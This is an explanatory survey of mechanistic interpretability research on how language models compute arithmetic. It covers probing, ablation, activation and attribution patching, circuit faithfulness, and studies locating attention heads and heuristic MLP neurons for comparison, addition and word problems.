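# Locating arithmetic concepts and mathematical skill inside language models

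## What it means to locate a concept or a skill in a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the characters "23 + 45 =", most current models continue with "68", although nobody wrote an addition routine into them. Training adjusted billions of numbers until the models predicted text well, and whatever procedure produces the "68" is somewhere in those numbers. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out these procedures by examining and altering a model's internal values. Much of this work is localisation, or finding the parts of the model that a given behaviour depends on.

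Researchers often study arithmetic because a sum has one right answer and they can change a single digit of a prompt while keeping everything else the same. In concept-level localisation, they look for the components that process one mathematical concept or operation, such as addition or "greater than", usually on short prompts like the one above. In task-level localisation, they look for the components that a model needs to perform well on a whole task, such as a test of school word problems. In both, a component is any part of a model that one can study or change: a layer, an attention head, a neuron or a single weight. The experiments require full access to a model's internals, so the findings apply primarily to the open models that researchers have used, most of which have 1 to 10 billion weights and none more than 123 billion.

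### From "23 + 45 =" to "68"

The model starts by cutting its input into tokens, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary includes two-digit numbers, "23 + 45 =" becomes four tokens (ignoring spaces): 23, +, 45 and =. Some models split numbers into single digits, so they need two predictions to produce the answer, "68". Researchers often avoid this by using only sums in which both numbers and the result are single tokens.

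For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of numbers that in a model of 8 billion weights has about four thousand entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running state at each token position. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. At any depth, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it, the stream is just the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. For one layer:

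stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Because the model adds its parts' contributions together, a researcher can remove one and leave the rest in place, which makes localisation feasible.

The attention output comes from attention heads, usually between eight and a few dozen per layer, which move information between positions. The model makes its prediction from the last position, that of "=", where the vector initially contains nothing about 23 or 45, so some heads have to bring that information over. At each position, a head divides its attention among that position and the earlier ones in shares that add up to 1, collects information from them in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. A head that gives "45" a share of 0.9 when working at "=" mostly copies part of what the stream at "45" contains.

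The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the entries of the stream and passes the sum through a function that turns negative values into zero or nearly zero. It then multiplies a fixed output vector by the result and adds the product to the stream. Suppose the stream has only two entries, and a neuron has the input weights (2, −1) and the output vector (0, 3). If the stream contains (3, 1), the sum is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the neuron adds 5 × (0, 3) = (0, 15). If the stream contains (0, 4), the sum is −4, the function turns it into 0, and the neuron adds nothing.

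The numbers 2, −1, 0 and 3 in this example are weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they are the same for every input. The neuron's outputs, 5 and 0, are activations, which the model computes for each input. Some localisation methods overwrite activations during a single run, while others delete weights, which changes the model for every input.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "=" by one more matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. A final step converts the logits into probabilities, and if the model gets the answer right, "68" has the highest. Real models also rescale the stream between steps, and many use a more elaborate MLP block, but the additive picture still holds. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, names Llama 3 as one model with such a block.

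### Probing, ablation and patching

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict some property of the input. For example, a researcher might record the activations at "=" after layer 15 for 1,000 sums, train a linear classifier to predict whether the result is above 50, and test it on 200 new sums. If it gets 190 right, the information is decodable at that point. A flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise, so careful researchers train a second probe on random labels. If the second probe scores 55% and the first scores 95%, the difference of 40 points is the first probe's selectivity.

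A probe cannot show that the model uses the information it decodes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) demonstrates this in an image model rather than a language model, using a 12-layer network trained to count the shapes in a picture, from 1 to 10, until it made no errors. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total from the patches of the image that contained shapes, with over 90% accuracy. But replacing those patches' activations with ones from a picture with a different count did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered the count poorly, but moving one shape's activations from a two-shape picture into a one-shape picture changed the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of pictures on a single trained model, so their results show that what a probe can decode and what affects the answer can differ,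 but not how often they do.

Researchers have to interfere with a model to learn what it uses. In ablation, they remove a component's contribution and measure how much worse the model performs. If a model gets 90 of 100 sums right, but only 30 after a researcher sets one attention head's output to zero, the head seems important. Some of the drop, however, may occur because zero is an arbitrary value that the later layers may never have received in training. Many researchers therefore replace the head's output with its average over many prompts. This is less disruptive, but it can still give the later layers an unfamiliar input. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of activations that lie on a circle, where the average is the centre, a value that no prompt produces.

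Activation patching avoids some of this by using a value from another input. A researcher runs the model on "23 + 45 =" and stores its activations, then runs it on "23 + 41 =" and replaces one head's output with that head's stored output. The usual measure is a logit difference, here the logit of 68 (the first answer) minus the logit of 64 (the second). If the difference is +4 on the first prompt, −4 on the second and +1 in the patched run, then patching that one head has moved the difference 5 of the 8 units towards 68, or 0.63 of the way.

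The direction of a patch determines what it tests. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with logic gates. Suppose a neuron fires only if two heads both deliver the right input. Restoring one head in a corrupted run then achieves nothing, while corrupting either head in a clean run breaks the answer. If either head is enough by itself, restoring one repairs the answer, and corrupting one does no harm because the other is still there. Patching from the clean run into the corrupted one therefore tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching the other way tests whether it is necessary, so a study that patches in only one direction can miss part of the circuit.

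The choice of prompts also matters, because patching traces only what differs between them. Both "23 + 45 =" and "23 + 41 =" contain a plus sign, so a component that only recognises the plus sign has the same activation in both runs, and patching between them cannot find it. Finding it requires prompts that keep the numbers and change the operation, such as "45 + 23 =" and "45 − 23 =". Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result is evidence only about the distribution of prompts used to produce it.

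Patching also needs a separate run for each component, and Llama 3.1 8B has more than 400,000 MLP neurons. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the score:

estimated effect = slope × (clean activation − corrupted activation)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 5 on the corrupted one, and each unit increase in the activation changes the logit difference by −0.5. The estimated effect is −0.5 × (2 − 5) = 1.5, so patching in the corrupted value should lower the logit difference by 1.5. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute all the activations and slopes.

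The slope gives only an approximate estimate of what patching would do, because the model's response is not a straight line. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compares the estimates with real patching for connections between components and reports an R² of 0.27, which means the estimates account for only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects. The estimates were also about twice too large. The paper argues that the method still finds circuits better than a slower automated search does, so the estimates may be good enough to draw up a shortlist. One common refinement averages the slope at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) use this version in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* Checking the effect of any single component still requires real patching.

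### Scoring what the search finds

The product of such a search is often a circuit, a subset of components and connections that is supposed to carry out the behaviour. The standard test keeps the circuit and ablates everything else, or patches it with values from a corrupted prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that remains:

faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

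The ablated score is the model's score when the circuit is ablated along with the rest of the model. If the logit difference is 5 for the full model, −3 for the fully ablated model and 3.4 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 6.4 / 8 = 0.8, a common target.

A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that were pushing the model away from the right answer, and below 0 if it does worse than the ablated model, so the score is not a percentage. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) kept the 5% of connections in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that mattered most for prompts like "10 + 50 =". The circuit scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box.

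They next searched on an even mixture of sums and box questions and found a single circuit with faithfulness scores of 0.92 on the sums and 0.70 on the boxes. Most of its connections came from one or the other of the two separate circuits, so a high faithfulness score does not show that the model handles all the prompts in the same way.

Researchers often compare two circuits by their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If two circuits of 100 connections each share 50, their overlap is 50 / 150 = 0.33, even though half of each circuit is shared. The overlap expected by chance is much lower, at only about 0.026 for two random selections of 5% of a model's connections. The circuit for one task may support another even when their overlap is small, so Kisako and colleagues also run one task's circuit on another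 task and measure its faithfulness there.

With these tools a phrase like "this head does addition" can mean quite different things. It may mean only that the sum is decodable from the head's output. The causal claims are stronger, and Barez and colleagues give each of them a formula:

- necessity = 1 − (score with the component ablated / full score)
- sufficiency = score with everything else replaced / full score
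- specificity = effect on the target behaviour / total effect on the target and a set of control behaviours

For the head whose removal cut the correct sums from 90 to 30, necessity is 1 − 30/90 = 0.67. If the same ablation also makes the model lose 45 correct answers on a subtraction test and 45 on a reading test, the head's specificity for addition is 60 / (60 + 45 + 45) = 0.4. A head can be necessary for addition without being specific to it, and this is probably true of many components in the early layers. Specificity also depends on which control tests the researcher includes. Without the reading test, the same head's specificity would be 60 / 105 = 0.57.

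A researcher can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a component that the model uses. When one head is ablated, other heads sometimes compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the ablated head looked less than a third as important as it was. Such redundancy is one reason why, according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

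### What a word problem requires

The concept-level question is which components process addition, or subtraction, or "greater than". The task-level question is which components a model's performance at mathematics depends on. They sound close enough that an answer to one might do for the other. A problem in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, shows how far apart they are:

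*A school library has 23 atlases and 45 dictionaries. It gives a quarter of these books to another school. How many books does it have left?*

Models usually write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering such problems. Here the steps would be 23 + 45 = 68, then 68 / 4 = 17, then 68 − 17 = 51. The addition is the same sum as before, and it is a small part of the work.

| Requirement | In the library problem | In "23 + 45 =" |
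|---|---|---|
| Reading | Atlases and dictionaries are all books; "a quarter" means a quarter of the total; the question is about what remains | Two numbers and a symbol |
| Choosing operations | Add, then divide, then subtract | The plus sign settles it |
| Calculating | Three calculations | One calculation |
| Writing steps | Put 68 and 17 into the text, where later steps can draw on them | None |
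| Formatting the answer | Finish with 51 in a form that the scoring program recognises | The next token is the answer |

A study of "23 + 45 =" tests only one kind of calculation. Even if it described a model's addition circuit perfectly, it might not show whether the model can identify addition as the first step of the library problem.

The reverse inference is no safer, because a GSM8K score depends on everything listed in the table. If a model reads and plans correctly 90% of the time, gets each of the three calculations right 98% of the time, and formats its answer properly 99% of the time, it will solve about 84% of problems like this one. Suppose a researcher then removes some weights and the score drops to zero. The model may have lost its ability to do arithmetic, or it may still add as well as before but be unable to set out steps or finish with a number. The researcher cannot tell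 which from the score alone.

Some experiments try to test these skills separately. Kisako and colleagues give models one task that asks for the value of an expression such as 2 * 1 + 3, another that asks only for the same expression spelled out in words, and a third that asks which part of 6 + 2 * 5 comes first. They also include word problems, but these prompts end with "The answer is" and the score depends on the first token that follows, so the model can't write out the steps that GSM8K, as people normally use it, requires.

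*Math Neurosurgery* (Christ, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) explicitly claims that the two kinds of search find different things. It introduces MathNeuro, a method for picking out weights that matter for mathematics and not for other text. Its related-work section lists six earlier studies of mathematics inside language models and says they do not identify "parameters critical for a model's overall math performance", only parameters that relate to processing different mathematical concepts.

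This seems a fair description of what most of the earlier studies set out to do, though it is a little too neat, since one of the six, by Rai and Yao, is about the neurons behind chain-of-thought arithmetic. The sentence could also be read as a stronger claim, that the components found on bare sums are not the ones wider performance depends on. That would be a fact about models, which a related-work section cannot establish. In their experiments, Christ and colleagues compare MathNeuro with two other ways of ranking a model's parts and with a random choice of weights, but not with the heads and neurons found in the earlier studies.

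Christ and colleagues point out that mathematical reasoning involves reasoning in natural language as well as direct computation, which suggests that a search on GSM8K would find much besides arithmetic. But GSM8K also requires calculation, so the components that do it probably affect the score. The components found by the search and those that calculate might well overlap without either set containing the other.

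Interventions are a better way to compare the components found on "23 + 45 =" with the weights found with GSM8K than matching the two lists, because the lists use different units. In a model whose residual stream has 4,096 entries, a single MLP neuron has at least 8,192 weights, half for input and half for output, and a method that ranks individual weights may select only a handful of them. One intervention is to ablate the components found on "23 + 45 =" and measure the change in the GSM8K score. The other is to remove the weights found with GSM8K and ask the model for 23 + 45.

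## Tracing numbers through the layers: comparison and addition

Until 2023, most of what researchers knew about how neural networks do arithmetic came from small networks trained only on arithmetic. That year, one team studied how models trained on ordinary text compare numbers, and another studied how such models perform the four basic operations. They reached much the same conclusion, that attention moves the numbers to the last position and MLP blocks there compute the answer.

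### A circuit for "greater than"

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads. It is too weak to add reliably, so they chose a comparison task it can do. Given "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should continue with a two-digit number above 32. They generated 10,000 such sentences from 120 nouns and 768 start years. Their main score was the probability difference, the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones. A perfect model would score 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817.

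An ordinary patch on one MLP also changes everything downstream of it, so it is hard to isolate that MLP's contribution. Hanna and colleagues therefore used path patching, which replaces a component's contribution along one chosen path and leaves its other connections unchanged. They took the replacement values from the same sentence with 01 as the start year. If a component normally raises the probability of years above 32, the patch makes it raise the probability of years above 01 instead, so invalid answers such as 15 become more likely.

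They worked backwards from the output and found the largest effects in the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 (counting from 0). An MLP works only on its own position, so something else had to bring the 32 to the end of the sentence. By patching the connections into these MLPs, they found seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9, most of which feed the MLP in layer 8.

To see what each part adds, the team used the logit lens, which multiplies a part's output by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits. The heads' outputs raised the logit of the start year itself. The MLPs in layers 9 and 10 raised the logits of the years above it, and the MLP in layer 11 raised those of roughly the first 50 years after it. The MLP in layer 8 acted mostly through the later MLPs.

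When everything outside this circuit received the 01 input, the probability difference was still 0.727, or about 89% of the original. When the circuit received the 01 input and the rest of the model received the real sentence, the difference fell to −0.366. So the circuit is necessary and mostly sufficient for these sentences.

It is less clear how the MLPs carry out the comparison. When Hanna and colleagues plotted the activations that enter them, the start years lay in order along a curve. Removing the dimensions of that plot barely changed the model's performance, even though a comparison seems to need such an ordering. Huang and Chang found the same gap between what one can decode and what a model uses in their shape-counting network.

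The name "greater than" also somewhat overstates what the circuit does. The circuit alone recovered 98.8% of performance on sentences of the form "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17", and 88.9% on a similar sentence about price ranges. When the researchers swapped the verbs so that the war ended in 1732 and started in the year 17-something, GPT-2 still predicted years above 32, using the same circuit. On "1732 is smaller than 17", which the circuit could have solved, the model used other components and repeated 32. It seems more accurate to call this a circuit for continuing with a larger number, which switches on in many contexts, including some where it gives the wrong answer.

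*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) finds a similar division of labour when a model chooses the greater of two numbers in its prompt. The model copies information about the first number to the position of the second, and MLP neurons then make local comparisons, each covering a specific range. Moving the activations along certain directions changes which number the model picks, so this evidence is causal.

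*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) uses probes. In four of seven open models, a probe trained to identify the larger number did much better than one that estimated both numbers and compared the estimates. The models have probably computed the comparison by the point where the probe reads their activations, though a probe cannot show that they use it.

### From operands to result

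In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) asked where the result of a calculation first appears, mainly in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers. Their prompts covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in six wordings, from "How much is 11 plus 7?" to "11 + 7 =", and each prompt began with two solved examples. They used causal mediation analysis, which is another name for activation patching. They took pairs of prompts that differ only in their numbers, such as "What is the sum of 11 and 7?" and "What is the sum of 25 and 7?", and patched the output of one attention block or MLP at a time, at each position, from the first run into the second. They then measured how far the probabilities moved from the second result, 32, towards the first, 18.

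With r for the first result, r′ for the second, P for the probabilities before the patch and P* for those after it, the measure is:

indirect effect = ½ × [(P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′)]

Suppose the patch raises the probability of 18 from 0.02 to 0.10 and lowers that of 32 from 0.60 to 0.40. The indirect effect is ½ × (0.08/0.02 + 0.20/0.40) = 2.25. Most of this comes from the first term, because the probability of 18 increases fivefold. The measure therefore gives more weight to changes in unlikely answers, but Stolfo and colleagues found the same locations when they repeated the analysis with log probabilities.

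In GPT-J, the effects were concentrated in a few places, which suggests the following sequence. The MLP in the first layer processes each number at that number's own position. Attention blocks in layers 11 to 18 then carry information about the numbers to the last position, where the MLPs around layers 19 and 20 turn it into information about the result and add that to the residual stream. When the researchers kept the numbers and changed the operation, they found that information about the operator took the same route.

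So far this is only plausible, because the late MLPs might simply be passing on the operands. Stolfo and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts that have different operands but the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Patching a component that carries the operands should still have an effect in these pairs, while patching one that carries the result should have none. The MLPs in the second half of the model, at the last position, accounted for 40.2% of the total MLP effect (measured on a log scale) in ordinary pairs, but only 4.4% in same-result pairs. The attention effects stayed in the same layers. I'd call this the best experiment in the paper, because the two explanations predict different results for this test.

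The pattern held in three other models with 2.8 to 7 billion weights, and it also appeared with training. Before fine-tuning, Pythia 2.8B answered only 0.9% of three-number questions correctly, and its late MLPs had little effect on its answers. After fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 39.7%, the late MLPs' share of the effect rose from 13.5% to 24.7%.

Stolfo and colleagues also tested whether these MLPs matter whenever the answer is a number. The late MLPs' share was 8.7% for questions like "Paul has 5 apples and 3 pens. How many pens does Paul have?" and 4.2% for facts about capitals and birthplaces. They then ranked the 4,096 entries of the layer 19 MLP's output by their effect. Half of the top 400 entries for sums in digits were also in the top 400 for sums in words, and 22% were in the top 400 for the pens question. The overlap with the top 400 for facts was no greater than chance.

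This makes the site fairly specific to calculation. It is not specific to addition, because the effect peaked at layers 19 and 20 for all four operations. The study treats each attention block as a whole and does not determine what the individual neurons compute, a question later work took up.

### Which heads, and how few

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, searched for individual attention heads involved in arithmetic, mainly in LLaMA2-7B, which has 1,024 heads. They patched in activations from prompts with the operation removed, so that "42 plus 34 is equal to" became "42 nothing 34 is equal to", and measured the drop in the right answer's logit. Fewer than 5% of the heads had much effect. Patching the strongest, in layer 12, lowered the logit by 14%. Most of the others were in layers 12 to 17, and the MLPs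 began to matter after that, as in GPT-J. Some heads attended to the numbers and others to the operator. Replacing the most important heads' outputs with averages cut accuracy by around 70%, while removing heads in random order cut it by about 2%.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of Llama-3-8B they could disable before it stopped adding. Their main prompts were sums of three numbers. For the first 15 of the 32 layers, they replaced the residual stream at each position with its average over prompts that have the same token there and different numbers elsewhere. The stream at "45" could still represent a 45 in the middle of a sum, but it contained no information about the 23 before it. In layers 15 and 16, the last position could attend to all the others. From layer 17 on, it could attend only to itself and the marker that opens the text.

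This stripped-down model solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the full model gets right. Mamidanna and colleagues call that share faithfulness, a simpler measure than the formula in the previous section. It was 85% for two-number addition and 71% for multiplication. They could also remove 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16 and keep 95.5% accuracy on the three-number sums. Three of the remaining five heads attended to one number each. Evidently the model does not need to add the first two numbers at an earlier position and pass on the subtotal.

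Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, by contrast, needed seven or eight layers of transfer, and even then their reduced versions kept only 62% and 65% of the correct additions.

The most recent of these studies, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2026), applied the logit lens after every attention block and MLP of the 44-layer GPT-NeoX-20B to follow the prediction as it forms. On prompts like "Please calculate 306 + 136 =", numbers became likely predictions from about layer 9, but they had little to do with the answer. The correct result emerged around layers 35 to 40 and became the top prediction only in the last layer. When the operands and the result were all below 100, the correct result emerged as early as layer 26 and became the top prediction by about layer 34.

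The logit lens can be misleading about when information arrives, though. It showed the plus sign at layer 37, with a probability of 0.99. But Baeumel and colleagues cut the probability of the right answer by more than 30% when they swapped in attention outputs from a subtraction prompt as early as layer 14. The operator must have reached the last position long before the lens showed it.

The same problem affects another of their findings. In 64% of the prompts, when either of the two numbers appeared as the top prediction after an attention block, only one of them ever did. They suggest that the model treats one number as the argument of a function and transforms the other. That is possible, but the other number may be in a form that the lens cannot read.

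| Study | Model and number of layers | Layers that bring the numbers to the last position | Layers where the result takes shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 12 | 5 to 9 | 8 to 11 |
| Stolfo and colleagues | GPT-J, 28 | 11 to 18 | Around 19 and 20 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B, 32 | Mostly 12 to 17 | From 17 |
| Mamidanna and colleagues | Llama-3-8B, 32 | 15 and 16 | From 17, readable from about 24 |
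| Baeumel and colleagues | GPT-NeoX-20B, 44 | About 12 to 19 | Readable from about 26 (small sums) or 35 (large sums) |

The findings agree well, considering that the methods differ. But all of these models are open and have at most 20 billion weights, and most of the experiments depend on numbers that fit in a single token. Mamidanna and colleagues name this as their biggest limitation, because the Qwen and Gemma models split numbers into digits. The sequence also seems to appear only in models that can do the task. GPT-2 XL, which answered at most 8% of Baeumel and colleagues' questions correctly, showed no clear difference between what its attention blocks and its MLPs did.

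### Do the same components matter for word problems?

Mamidanna and colleagues tested their stripped-down Llama-3-8B on other ways of asking for a sum. It did perfectly on "The sum of 23 and 45 is", but failed on word problems such as one that gives John 23 cookies and Jane 45 and asks how many they have together. The full model gets 99.8% of these right, and the stripped-down model kept only 0.5% of those correct answers. On a line of Python code that adds two variables and prints the total, it kept 0.1%. Neither prompt requires written steps or more than one addition, so long reasoning does not explain the failure.

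The experiment shows that the components found on sums are not enough by themselves to solve word problems, but it does not test whether they contribute. The stripped-down model cannot move information about the numbers between positions in its first 15 layers, which a word problem may require, for instance to connect 45 with Jane's cookies. The full model could still use the same heads and late MLPs for the addition after processing the story.

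Removing the heads is a better test of whether word problems depend on them, and Zhang and colleagues did this in LLaMA2-7B. Accuracy fell from 34.7% to 11.8% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, but only from 42.9% to 42.6% on the humanities questions of MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, so the damage was not general. However, some of their addition prompts were already very short stories about apples, so this is not a pure test of transfer from bare sums.

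They then repeated the search on GSM8K, changing instructions such as "Calculate the number of gigabytes" to "Describe the location of gigabytes" to get the comparison prompts. Six of the ten most important heads were also in the top ten for equations and direct questions. That is a Jaccard overlap of 6/14, or 0.43, where two random sets of ten heads would usually share none. Removing different groups of heads had these effects on accuracy:

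| Heads removed | Change on simple calculations | Change on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The six shared heads | −56% | −52% |
| The four found only on GSM8K | −2% | −26% |

The shared heads attend mainly to numbers and operators, and the other four mainly to words and punctuation. This is some of the most direct evidence that the two kinds of search find some, but not all, of the same things. The GSM8K figures are presumably relative drops, since LLaMA2-7B solves only 14.6% of the problems to begin with. A 26% drop would then be about four percentage points. The search scores heads by their effect on a single token, so it could miss heads that matter only while the model writes out its steps.

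Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned only the top 32 heads they had found, about 1% of the weights in LLaMA2-7B, and compared this with fine-tuning the whole model. The training data came from four sets of word problems (GSM8K, AddSub, SingleEq and SVAMP). The scores below are percentages. CSQA and MMLU test general question answering.

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B, all weights | 7B, 32 heads | 13B before | 13B, all weights | 13B, 32 heads |
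|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 14.6 | 24.6 | 27.4 | 28.7 | 44.6 | 46.3 |
| AddSub | 30.5 | 53.7 | 50.6 | 33.7 | 62.2 | 61.1 |
| SingleEq | 65.4 | 68.2 | 69.7 | 76.6 | 79.8 | 82.2 |
| SVAMP | 34.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| MMLU | 46.0 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 54.8 | 50.2 | 55.0 |
| CSQA | 59.8 | 54.0 | 59.6 | 67.3 | 62.0 | 67.2 |

Training 32 heads did about as well as training the whole model, without the loss of around five points on the general tests. So heads located through calculation are at least a good place to train a model on word problems. But the table has no benchmark of bare sums, so it cannot show whether the models became better at calculating or at reading the problems.

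The table also has no row for 32 heads chosen at random. That would be the most useful comparison, because changing few weights may protect general ability regardless of which weights they are. Some of the paper's other results fit that explanation. When Zhang and colleagues also trained all the MLPs, the GSM8K score rose further, to 29.2%, but the MMLU score fell to 43.9%. They also scaled up the gradients for the selected heads, which is another difference from ordinary fine-tuning.

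A better score also doesn't prove that the altered heads supply the skill. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, found small sets of heads whose removal, without any training, improves a model's performance on a task. Some heads evidently interfere with the task, and fine-tuning could help partly by reducing their effect.

A later method locates components using written solutions to word problems instead of bare sums. Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, point out that a one-token answer gives researchers an obvious place to intervene, but a multi-step solution does not. They therefore pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and look for the token that changes the final answer. They then find the heads and neurons whose outputs, when doubled, favour the right token at that point, and train only those. This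 raised accuracy by up to 11.4% on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark built from GSM8K templates, while changing as few as 1.59% of the components and having little effect on general tests.

In one example, Gemma-2-9b is solving a problem about absences among 67 fourth-graders. It correctly calculates that 67 − 38 = 29 of the pupils are boys and states that 6 girls were absent. It then goes wrong at the next word, writing "but no" instead of "but the". Because the arithmetic up to that point is right, there is no reason to expect that a search on "67 − 38 =" would find the components behind the mistake.

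## Neurons that respond to number patterns

Stolfo and colleagues left open what the individual neurons in the late MLPs compute. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that most of the important neurons respond to simple patterns, such as a result between 150 and 180. Together, many of these neurons make the correct answer more likely than the others. They call this a "bag of heuristics".

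### Finding and sorting the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B in most detail and repeated the main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Their prompts were bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and no solved examples. For each of the four operations, they used 100 prompts that the model answers correctly to find the circuit and another 100 to test it. They patched one attention head or MLP at a time, at each position, replacing its activation with the one from another randomly chosen prompt, such as "21 + 17 =".

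As in earlier studies, the circuit in Llama3-8B consists of a few attention heads, some shared by all four operations, that feed the later MLPs at the last position. Six heads were enough for addition, and faithfulness ranged from 0.90 for multiplication to 0.98 for subtraction. A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last position and only from layer 16 on, so the team focused on the MLPs in the last 16 layers.

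They then patched the neurons in those MLPs one by one, and very few had a large effect. When they kept the top 200 in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and set the others to their average activations, the circuit's faithfulness remained high. The faithfulness score is lenient, though, because it divides the correct answer's logit by the largest logit. If the correct answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong one has 20, the score before rescaling is 0.95, even though the model gets the sum wrong.

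To see what a neuron responds to, Nikankin and colleagues plotted its activation for every pair of numbers. Many of the plots showed stripes, blocks or grids that a person can recognise. From these they defined five types of heuristic neuron:

| Type | Responds when | Example from Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the result, lies in an interval | Subtraction results from 150 to 180 (layer 24) |
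| Remainder | One of the numbers, or the result, leaves a given remainder | Subtraction results divisible by 8 (layer 29) |
| Digit pattern | One of the numbers, or the result, has certain digits in certain places | Addition results with a 6 in the tens place (layer 31) |
| Identical operands | Both numbers are the same | Subtractions such as 45 − 45, where it raises the logit of 0 (layer 30) |
| Multiple results | The result is one of two to four unrelated values (division only) | Division results of 1, 2, 7 or 8 (layer 24) |

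An automatic test sorted the neurons by pattern. For example, if 1,000 subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, the test takes the 1,000 subtractions that activate a neuron most and counts how many have a result in that range. If at least 600 do, the neuron gets the label for that range. For patterns in the result, the test also considers how much the neuron's output vector raises the logit of the correct answer. A neuron can get several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 top neurons for each operation got at least one. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, applied the same test to neurons that Llama-3-8B uses for addition in sums, word problems and code alike. Among these neurons, digit patterns in the result were the most common type, followed by remainders and ranges.

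Neurons that respond to only one of the two numbers usually don't promote plausible answers. One neuron in layer 16 is active when the numbers are small, but the tokens it promotes most include 922 and 873. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that such neurons prepare information for later layers.

### What happens when a type is missing

To check that the model needs these neurons, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons with one label to zero and tested the model on 100 prompts that fit that label's pattern and 100 that don't. Before the ablation, the model got 95% of the prompts right on average. Afterward, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points on the prompts that fit the pattern and by less on the others.

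That still leaves most of the answers correct, because some neurons fail to respond to prompts they should cover, and each prompt also fits many other patterns whose neurons still work. In a second experiment, the team listed all the patterns that a single prompt fits and removed the best-matching neurons for those patterns. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of heuristic neurons whose patterns the prompt does not fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The second experiment is better evidence for the theory, because the researchers could identify the neurons a prompt depends on from its numbers alone.

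The team also examined Pythia-6.9B at intervals during its training, starting at 23,000 steps, the earliest saved version with good arithmetic. The neurons in the final set appeared gradually, and at each stage they already accounted for an average of 79% of all the heuristic neurons' contribution. The researchers found no sign of an earlier method that the heuristics replaced.

### One sum worked through

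Take 142 + 122 = 264. Two of the layer 31 neurons that Nikankin and colleagues describe fit this sum. One responds to results between 240 and 270, and the other to results with a 6 in the tens place. Suppose that two more neurons respond to even results and to results that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. Each neuron raises the logits of the numbers that fit its pattern. With invented amounts, five of the candidates would score as follows:

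| Pattern | 264 | 266 | 269 | 254 | 164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 240 and 270 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 in the tens place | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder 4 when divided by 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **5.5** | **4.5** | **4.5** | **4** | **3.5** |

None of these neurons singles out 264, but 264 is the only number that fits all four patterns, so it gets the highest total. The real neurons follow such patterns less exactly. The ten tokens that the range neuron raises most are all in the 250s, and the ten that the tens-place neuron raises most all end in 63 or 64. The model needs many such neurons for their biases to cancel out.

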